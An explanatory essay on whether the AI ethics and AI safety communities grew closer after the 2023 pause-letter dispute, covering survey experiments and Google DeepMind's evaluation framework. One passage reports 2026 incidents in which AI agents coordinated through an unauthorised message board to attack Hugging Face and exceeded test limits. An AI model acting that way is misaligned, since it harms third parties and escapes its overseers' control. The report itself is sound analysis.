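# Whether AI Ethics and AI Safety Grew Closer After 2023

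## The dispute of 2023 and three ways to tell whether it narrowed

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems that companies and governments already use. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems under control and prevent large-scale accidents and misuse. The two communities developed separately, and in the spring of 2023 prominent members of each argued publicly over which harms deserved attention. Since then, AI companies, government institutes and international panels have worked on both kinds of harm. Some observers conclude that the dispute is ending or was never fundamental. Others think the two communities still have different goals and that one has only adopted the other's terms.

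### Two communities

AI ethics took shape around decisions that software makes about people. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, traces the field's early work to studies of bias in image recognition, in language models and in COMPAS, a program for predicting which defendants will reoffend. Researchers in the field also study the workers who label training data, the collection of data without consent, and the situation of people who are turned down by an automated system and cannot contest the result. These are present harms, meaning that researchers have already documented them from systems in use. The community's main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), and the proceedings of both go back to 2018.

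AI safety began with a more abstract worry. According to Curtis and colleagues, researchers have asked for about thirty years what might happen if AI surpassed human abilities. People might lose control over important decisions, or a system might pursue a badly chosen goal without limit. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or comparable damage, and existential risk is the subset that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently damage its future. Much of the daily work is less dramatic and concerns errors in unfamiliar conditions, backdoors that attackers plant in models, and ways of understanding how models work internally.

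The two communities also define failure differently. To an AI ethics researcher, a lending model that turns down applicants from one poor district has failed even if it does exactly what the bank bought it to do. A safety researcher worries first about a system that does something its makers did not intend or cannot stop, or that helps a malicious user do large-scale damage.

Safety research has no conference of the same standing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed venue devoted exclusively to it, and had to collect many safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, on how the community holds together without such a venue. Members write on the online forums LessWrong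 and the Alignment Forum, and the latter's moderators admit only contributors they judge to be experts. Members also take career advice from the organisation 80,000 Hours, run forecasting platforms and offer large prizes. Much of the research comes from AI companies or from nonprofits funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Comparing the two fields by their conference papers alone would therefore leave out a good part of safety research.

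### March to June 2023

The confrontation began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation to "nonhuman minds". Further down, it asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

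The letter's first footnote cited a paper from the AI ethics community to support the statement that AI can pose profound risks. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published at FAccT in 2021, criticizes large language models for their environmental costs and built-in biases. The footnote listed it directly above *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence.

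Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered the letter on 31 March. According to the summary at the top of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In passages that appear in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the dangers they put first were the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the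 concentration of power in few hands.

Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who also objected in the story, fits neither camp neatly. She had co-written a paper, also in the footnote, on AI as a contributor to existential risk. She objected because her argument was about AI as it already was and its influence on decisions about climate change and nuclear war, a risk that did not require human-level AI.

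The Future of Life Institute denied that it had ignored anyone. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), also dated 31 March, listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms of AI "of any capacity", and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges".

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter text, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sentence did not mention bias or labour, although Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that societies could manage several risks at once.

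The editors of *Nature* took the opposite side in June, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023), two scholars with ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that people can worry about two things at once. They added a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They argued that the editors could not know that AI doesn't threaten humanity, without claiming to know that it does. This is a good answer to the dismissal of doomsday, but a weaker one to the distraction argument, which holds that concern about catastrophic risk takes attention and money away from present harms, because a person's ability to worry about two things is little evidence of how newspapers and ministries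 divide their time.

### What "sociotechnical" means

Some researchers thought both sides had drawn the line in the wrong place, and called their own view "sociotechnical". They considered an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it, and treated harm as a property of the whole and not of the model alone.

Suppose a company builds a model to sort job applications and tests it for bias on 1,000 of them, half from men and half from women, all equally qualified. The model shortlists 50 men and 50 women, so it passes. But it also ranks the shortlist, and it takes off a few points for gaps in employment, which more of the women have. The recruiters have time for only 40 interviews and work down from the top, so they see 30 men and 10 women. Nobody changed the model after the test, and recruiters with time for 100 interviews would have seen as many women as men.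 A test of the ranking would have caught the problem, but the tester would have to know how recruiters use the list to know that the ranking matters.

Andrew Selbst and four co-authors had described this kind of mistake in fairness research in 2019. The reading list in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) includes their paper as a warning about five "traps". One is to leave out the social setting, as the company's testers did. Another is to overlook how a new tool changes the organisation that adopts it, and a third is to assume that a technical fix must exist.

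The sociotechnical approach can also be applied to future harms. If a model refuses in testing to help design a pathogen, the public's safety also depends on who can get a copy without the safeguards, whether anyone reads the usage logs, and whether a rival's release date pushes the company to skip its last round of checks. Curtis and colleagues include work on future superintelligence in the research that could use a sociotechnical framing.

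In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson turned this into a public argument. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson had recently led the White House science office. They pointed out that AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current products, and that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest models. These decisions were setting priorities, and Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate to the critical questions. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit either the current or the potential dangers of advanced AI.

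That argument contains two separate claims. The first is that engineers cannot make AI safe by working on models alone. The hiring case supports this, and even a researcher who cares only about extinction could accept it, because that researcher would have good reason to want sociologists studying why laboratories cut corners. The second claim is about what safety should protect. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes a passage from the article that lists human rights, social justice and democracy among the things to protect.

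The second claim met resistance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and keeping banks' loan decisions fair were different projects and needed different names. He suspected that researchers on bias were widening the term to suppress work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred narrower terms. Nelson answered that the broad meaning was the older one, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. By March 2024, people on every side were using the phrase "AI safety" and disputing who got to define it.

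### Three claims, three tests

People now make three claims about the divide. The first is that observers overstated it from the start, and the record of 2023 gives this some support. Dori-Hacohen's work spanned both fields before the dispute began. Gebru and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who works on technical safety, both signed a 2023 FAccT statement on AI harms and policy. VentureBeat reported that Nelson spoke for a working group that considered both present harms and uncertain future hazards urgent.

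The second claim is that the divide was real and is closing. Its supporters can point to new bodies such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name combines the two fields' terms. The third claim is that the divide persists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use that word, though they also see efforts to bridge the divide. They describe how apparent peace can mislead, since one group may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities.

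These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "divide" can refer to what people study, whom they work with or what they want. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging problems, communities and worldviews. They examine only the first and leave the other two to sociologists and anthropologists. With one change, their distinction gives three tests of whether AI ethics and AI safety have grown closer.

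- Shared topics: both communities study the same problems.
- Collaboration: members of the two communities work, publish or meet together.
- Shared priorities: the two communities agree on what matters most and who should decide.

The change is in priorities. A worldview is hard to observe and perhaps even harder to change, but priorities show up in budgets, rankings of risk and the rules people fight for. A utilitarian and a civil-rights lawyer may never agree about ethics but still want a regulator to do the same thing first.

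The communities can pass the test of shared topics without passing the others. For instance, both study how to explain what a model does, but AI ethics researchers have mostly wanted explanations that help a person understand or challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers have wanted to monitor and control the model. The dispute over the pause letter was similar. Both sides asked for watermarking, but each thought the other's main concern was the wrong place to start, or at least less urgent than its own.

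The workshop that Valenzuela and Harding record is a clear example of collaboration. On 16 and 17 November 2023, Lazar and others brought safety researchers together at Stanford with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Hadfield-Menell presented a theorem from work with Simon Zhuang about a person who cares about several things, can measure only some of them, and tells a machine to maximise those. Under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises for long enough will leave that person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps sacrificing the things left out of its target to increase the things included. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to a group of people who each care about a different thing. If the designers of a recommender system leave out what one member cares about, the system makes that member worse off, rather than merely failing to benefit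 them. This turned a standard argument for taking AI safety seriously into an argument for including people whom designers overlook. Some in the audience doubted how far the theorem applies to real systems, since it treats the things people care about as independent of one another. The two communities had found a common problem, but that does not show how the participants would have divided a research budget between loan decisions and loss of control.

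Two groups that never speak can still agree on priorities and lobby for the same law. This test covers both what matters most and who should decide. In their texts of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors were far apart on what matters most, but closer on who should decide than the tone suggested. Both at least opposed letting a powerful few decide alone. The institute wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and the four authors refused to "adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals". They differed on what should come next. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to write safety protocols during a pause, while the four authors wanted regulators to turn to transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

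Passing all three tests would not necessarily be good news either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis could dilute lines of research that do better apart. They also argue that some of the disagreement reflects a real difference in values, which a healthy field ought to keep.

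## Whether the divide was overstated: the arguments and the experiments

Anyone who thinks observers overstated the divide has to explain why so many of the people involved believed in it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) attributes that belief to two stereotypes, which it argues the press and social media exaggerated. One is that AI ethics researchers care mainly about social harms, see them as symptoms of an unequal society and regard the excitement about AI as hype. The other is that AI safety researchers care mainly about extinction, treat it as a technical problem and take their morals from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Bristow and colleagues published a short version in the 2024 proceedings of AIES, so the argument reached AI ethics researchers through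 one of their own conferences.

### Two camps or many

According to Bristow and colleagues, people don't divide neatly into an ethics camp and a safety camp. They disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and a person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Open-source developers, computer security specialists and investors often belong to neither camp. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem is misleading because it will continue for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" is a poor label for loss of control if that could do serious damage within a decade.

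The practical worry is that people will start to conform to the stereotypes. Once opinions divide into two fixed sets, fewer people will say publicly that the other side is right about something, and political scientists have found that conflicts then escalate more easily.

People can hold varied views and still divide into blocs, however, as voters do in elections. Bristow and colleagues also list some serious differences. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, but AI ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. That disagreement contributes to most of the others, including those over how to spend money, how strict regulation should be and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two communities also differ in their values, as safety researchers mostly try to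 protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. Bristow and colleagues withheld several references and thanked their reviewers anonymously because the topic was so sensitive, which suggests that the conflict did not exist mainly in the media.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. On priorities, Bristow and colleagues suggest that an institution can assign different concerns to different teams. Both kinds of work could then continue, but someone would still have to divide the budget between the teams.

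One could also try to remove the divide by defining AI safety broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the idea that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. By that definition, an audit of a lending model is safety research. They acknowledge that the definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

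In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, attributes the conflict mainly to misunderstanding. He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely objected to work on bias or privacy, but they were annoyed by demands that they stop talking about extinction. This asymmetry is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because safety researchers already have ministers' attention and so have little reason to ask for it.

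His chapter also undercuts its own diagnosis. Häggström writes that the central question is whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, one of the critics he quotes, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, society should spend the money elsewhere, and if she is wrong, silencing safety researchers would be reckless. Häggström argues that the risk is real because machines may soon exceed humans in the abilities needed to take power, and nobody has a convincing plan for giving them the right goals. The two sides understand each other well enough, but they disagree about a factual question with enormous stakes.

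Häggström's more useful suggestion is to add a third group, the accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the main threat to a good future with AI. Any two of the three groups can then side against the third. For example, in a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that AI poses no existential threat, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Häggström would prefer AI ethics and AI safety to unite against the accelerationists. The third possible alliance, between AI safety and the accelerationists, seemed absurd to him until he read Émile Torres's work.

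### Different roots

Torres and Timnit Gebru set out that view in a 2024 *First Monday* paper, which Gebru's institute presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements with high hopes for technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system far more intelligent than anything yet known, go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Torres concludes that even safety researchers who want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they would join the race as soon as they thought the technical problem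 was solved.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a specific task because they know what it is supposed to do. AGI has no such specification, so nobody can say what passing a test would mean. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks. A safety researcher could accept the premise but conclude that better tests are needed, or a pause until they exist. The two sides would still disagree about whether "safe AGI" is a research goal at all.

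The historical argument is a weaker reply to warnings about extinction, because a claim with disreputable origins can still be true. Bristow and colleagues borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and people's particular conceptions of it. Someone can want AI to be safe and still reject the conception in which AGI is humanity's destiny. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias. Häggström says they cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The history still matters for trust, and Häggström himself concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings about extinction and then race ahead.

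*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how safety researchers form their beliefs. It appeared in the same special issue, which Ahmed and Torres discussed on Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*. The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Its example is a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers on the community's forums. The community supplies the student's reading, career plan and standards of evidence. Funding helped the community grow, notably grants in 2022 from a fund financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, and it survived the collapse of his cryptocurrency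 exchange.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a joint workshop will have limited effect, because people trained on forecasts and forum posts may disagree with people trained on fieldwork about what counts as a finding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern, that safety researchers lost some of academia's strengths when they left behind its flaws. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their study, so it can't show how far apart the two communities are. AI ethics could turn out to be just as close-knit.

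Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the idea of a split in July 2023. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, Bender points out that "schism" implies a whole that later broke apart, and calls the framing ahistorical. Bristow and colleagues largely agree about the history, but they add that many members of the two communities have never had a serious exchange, and see this as a reason to introduce them to each other. Bender is less interested in bringing them together, and describes one group as spreading "fears inspired by fantasies" and the other as addressing "actual harms". On either account, the two communities were never united, so any closeness after 2023 would be new.

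### The distraction argument

Much of the anger in 2023 came from the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt this argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
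- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

A second premise holds that these effects distract from harms that AI is causing today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, which is a good objection. They are less persuasive on legislation, where they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Legislators had to spend time on the vetoed bill before it reached him, so it is evidence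 that catastrophic risk did take up some of their attention. The deepfake laws show that legislators still addressed present harms, though perhaps for less time than they would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction may occur.

Häggström points out that the argument assumes a fixed pool of attention. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on the harms of AI, 70 about ethics topics and 30 about safety. If the total stays at 100 and safety coverage doubles to 60, ethics drops to 40. But stories about extinction might persuade the editor that readers want more about AI in general. If the total rises to 150 and safety gets 60, ethics gets 90. Coverage of ethics grows whenever the total grows by more than safety does. Ethics' share still falls in this example, from 70% to 60%, so an AI ethics researcher could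 complain of losing ground, and a safety researcher could reply, just as accurately, that ethics was getting more coverage than before.

Häggström cites a comparison of several measures from before and after the spring of 2023, in which AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of that year. He adds that too much else was going on to say what caused the gain.

### What the survey experiments found

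Experiments can avoid that problem because the researchers decide who reads what. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online surveys between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for each topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

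The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the correction, three or four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
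|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the other three rows would be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this result narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Based on the published p-value, the effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. In every group of Study 3, participants considered immediate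 harms more likely than existential ones.

Reading about extinction for a few minutes does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, far less than the months of coverage that critics had in mind.

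The surveys also can't settle how institutions divide their money and time. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation with £10 million can't give £8 million to each of two programmes, and a parliamentary committee that gives a slot to a witness on bioweapons can't give the same slot to one on benefit fraud software. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. The complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected are mostly about institutions, with critics objecting that safety organisations place sympathetic people in influential jobs, recruit students and shape how governments respond. All of that could happen without the public worrying any less about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's study as evidence about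 individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Warnings of extinction may not have distracted the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They report, from a test of messages with 1,063 respondents, that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If warnings of extinction have crowded out other work, they have more likely done so among funders, officials and company executives, who heard them directly and often. A proper test would follow the same foundations and ministries over several years and compare their spending with the plans they had made before the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This suggests that their funding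 did not collapse, but it gives little indication of how fast their budgets would otherwise have grown.

### Present and future after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, which made it harder to treat loss of control as only a future risk. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic reported incidents in which its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Agents that exceed their limits are now causing harm, although this harm is far short of extinction and does not settle the dispute about the worst outcomes.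 The incidents also fit what Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued in 2023, that harm follows from the acts of people and corporations. At Anthropic, people set up the test wrongly and ran the models without the usual safeguards, and the affected organisations had no say in it. A safety researcher and an AI ethics researcher could now investigate the same break-in, one to find out why the agents kept going and the other to establish who is accountable to the victims.

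## Google DeepMind's sociotechnical safety evaluation

In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a sociotechnical way to test generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) argued that testing a model alone can't establish whether it is safe, since the same answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Its list of harms covers concerns of AI ethics, such as stereotyped pictures of nurses, and of AI safety, such as instructions for making a new biological hazard.

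Weidinger and colleagues took the idea from system safety, a tradition in engineering. Older methods examined each part of an industrial process separately, worked out how it could fail, and added up the results to judge the safety of the whole. This suits a process with few surprises, but it misses accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as designed. Weidinger and colleagues thought most AI evaluators were still examining parts separately.

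### The three layers

| Layer | What evaluators study | Typical methods | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, training data and filters | Standard test sets, human ratings, attempts to provoke harmful output | Companies that build models |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system or see its output | Experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Companies that build applications |
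| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside groups |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once and study the same harm at each. For dangerous biological information, they would check at the first layer whether the model can produce it. At the second, they might measure how hard it is for a malicious user to get and apply the information, or how often someone using the model as a laboratory assistant accidentally follows a hazardous instruction. At the third, they would model how the resulting hazard could spread.

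In the last column of the table, Weidinger and colleagues assigned the broadest questions to people outside the AI companies, because governments hold public data and can follow an effect for years. They also noted that the same company often builds both the model and the application. Google does both, so under this scheme it would have the main responsibility for the first two layers.

### Misinformation, from output to public trust

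The paper uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators check a model's statements against a source such as Wikipedia, or use a test set such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon led several news outlets to report a real one, and the US stock market briefly fell.

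Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions about health. The first gets 20 wrong and the second gets 50 wrong, so the first does better on a capability test. But the first gives no sources, and its users believe 18 of its errors. The second links to its sources, and its users catch all but 10 of its errors, so the less accurate chatbot misleads people less often. Neither count predicts what happens when a whole health service adopts one of the chatbots. Ten scattered errors about vitamins might have no visible effect, but ten errors about the same vaccine could lower vaccination rates across a district.

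Safeguards can also work less well in use than they appear to when tested in isolation. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which warning labels on false content made people more likely to believe unlabeled content. If labels on AI-generated content have the same effect, a company that labels most fakes could make the ones it misses more convincing. Detecting this would require an experiment with people.

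For the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues suggest tracking public trust in the media or measuring how much synthetic material ends up in public sources of information. One study they describe compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system. Such comparisons measure harm most directly, but it is hard to rule out other causes, and the results arrive after the system is in use. Capability tests provide earlier but less direct evidence, so Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation to continue throughout a system's life.

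### What the reviews found missing

The team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these assessed the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer and 5.3% the systemic layer. Three quarters examined text. The team found four evaluations of audio and none of video.

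Some topics had many tests, but nearly all of them measured the same few things. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping. Of these, 60 dealt only with text, and 17% measured links between gender and occupation. Several tests of discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

The count included only evaluations already applied to generative AI, and ChatGPT was less than a year old. Nobody could have measured its long-term effect on public trust, so part of the shortage at the systemic layer was unavoidable. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the shortage at the human interaction layer, where a simple experiment doesn't need years of data.

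Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the exercise more systematically. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and AI companies' technical documents, and classified more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They again found few evaluations of audio, of people using the systems or of wider effects. The risk areas with the thinnest coverage included harm to human autonomy, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and malicious use, which includes fraud and weapons, so safety researchers had as much reason to complain as ethics researchers did.

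Rauh and colleagues also explain how a narrow test can become a standard. Researchers designed two test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers of large models later adopted them as general measures of social bias, and researchers who tested image generators copied the focus on gender and occupation. By then, 23% of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured the association between gender and occupation. A model could do well on every test of that association and still treat older or disabled people badly.

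The second review is a useful check on the first, but its cut-off date is only two months later, so it can't show whether anyone acted on the first one's findings. Largely the same team wrote both.

### A testing method and a research agenda

*STAR* (2024) later turned the approach into a procedure for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. The results of such exercises are often hard to compare because each exercise follows its own practices. With STAR, a program generates the testers' instructions from a set of parameters, so organisers can direct effort towards a particular risk. They match tasks to people with relevant expertise or from a relevant demographic group, and use an arbitration step that takes the raters' reasons into account. This brings AI ethics' long-standing concern about whose judgement counts into an ordinary safety procedure.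 STAR still mainly tests what the model produces, so it improves work at the best-covered layer more than at the other two.

Curtis and colleagues, working outside Google, addressed the same problem in an agenda dated January 2025. It grew out of conversations in 2023, mostly at a workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, among people who wanted more collaboration between groups that usually worked separately. Seven of its 15 proposals are about governance, five about understanding AI systems and three about social effects. They include clearer legal liability, support for whistleblowers at AI companies, studies of AI accidents in their social setting, and ways to measure the impact of AI on social media.

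The selection process favoured agreement because Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that had little support among the participants. They also dropped ideas that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That limit is sensible for a research agenda, but it removed some of the most direct ways to change who makes decisions about AI. The question of who decides still comes up in the proposal on public deliberation, according to which such processes need real power over AI governance to avoid "democracy washing".

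### What Google publishes about its models

A company could accept the three layers in its research papers and ignore them when it releases a product. Google's main public record of a release is the model card, a short document on how a model was designed and tested. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had repeated a promise at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google said it had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. When the card appeared, a governance expert called it meagre, and Google told Fortune it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.

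Google has since published model cards more regularly. It updated the card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists at least six other cards dated between late August and early November, two of them for audio models. The audio cards are progress in an area where the 2023 review found four evaluations, though a model can have a card without being tested well on, say, how it treats different dialects.

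The model card format favours the capability layer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the cards cover "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance", which are mostly facts about the model. A card issued at launch can forecast the model's effects on society but can't measure them, because they haven't happened yet. Google does update its cards and could add such findings later, but its example of an update is new test results after a change to the model. Finding out whether Gemini 4 Argon has changed how people judge the news would require studies done after its release.

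Google (2026) describes testing that goes somewhat further, with large-scale evaluations and red teaming of its products as well as its models, including agents and systems that draw on a user's personal information. Product tests can cover the human interaction layer if they involve real users in realistic situations. If staff or other models play the users, the tests mainly show how the product responds to them.

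Google handles catastrophic risk under a separate set of rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers "severe risks" from the most capable models. Google identifies capability levels at which a model could pose such a risk without extra protection, tests for those levels throughout the model's life, and plans what to do if a model reaches one. The first version came out in May 2024, seven months after the three-layer framework, and Google had revised it three times by April 2026. Google DeepMind publishes the full results in safety reports and summarises them in the model cards, so a single model card covers both kinds of risk even though the company manages them differently.

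The difference affects what happens after a bad result. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a defined level triggers a response Google planned in advance. For breaches of its content policies, Google describes further training, filters and instructions that steer the model. Weidinger and colleagues wanted evaluations to have "real consequences" and thought companies should be able to delay or stop a release, but they set no level of discrimination or public mistrust at which a company should do so.

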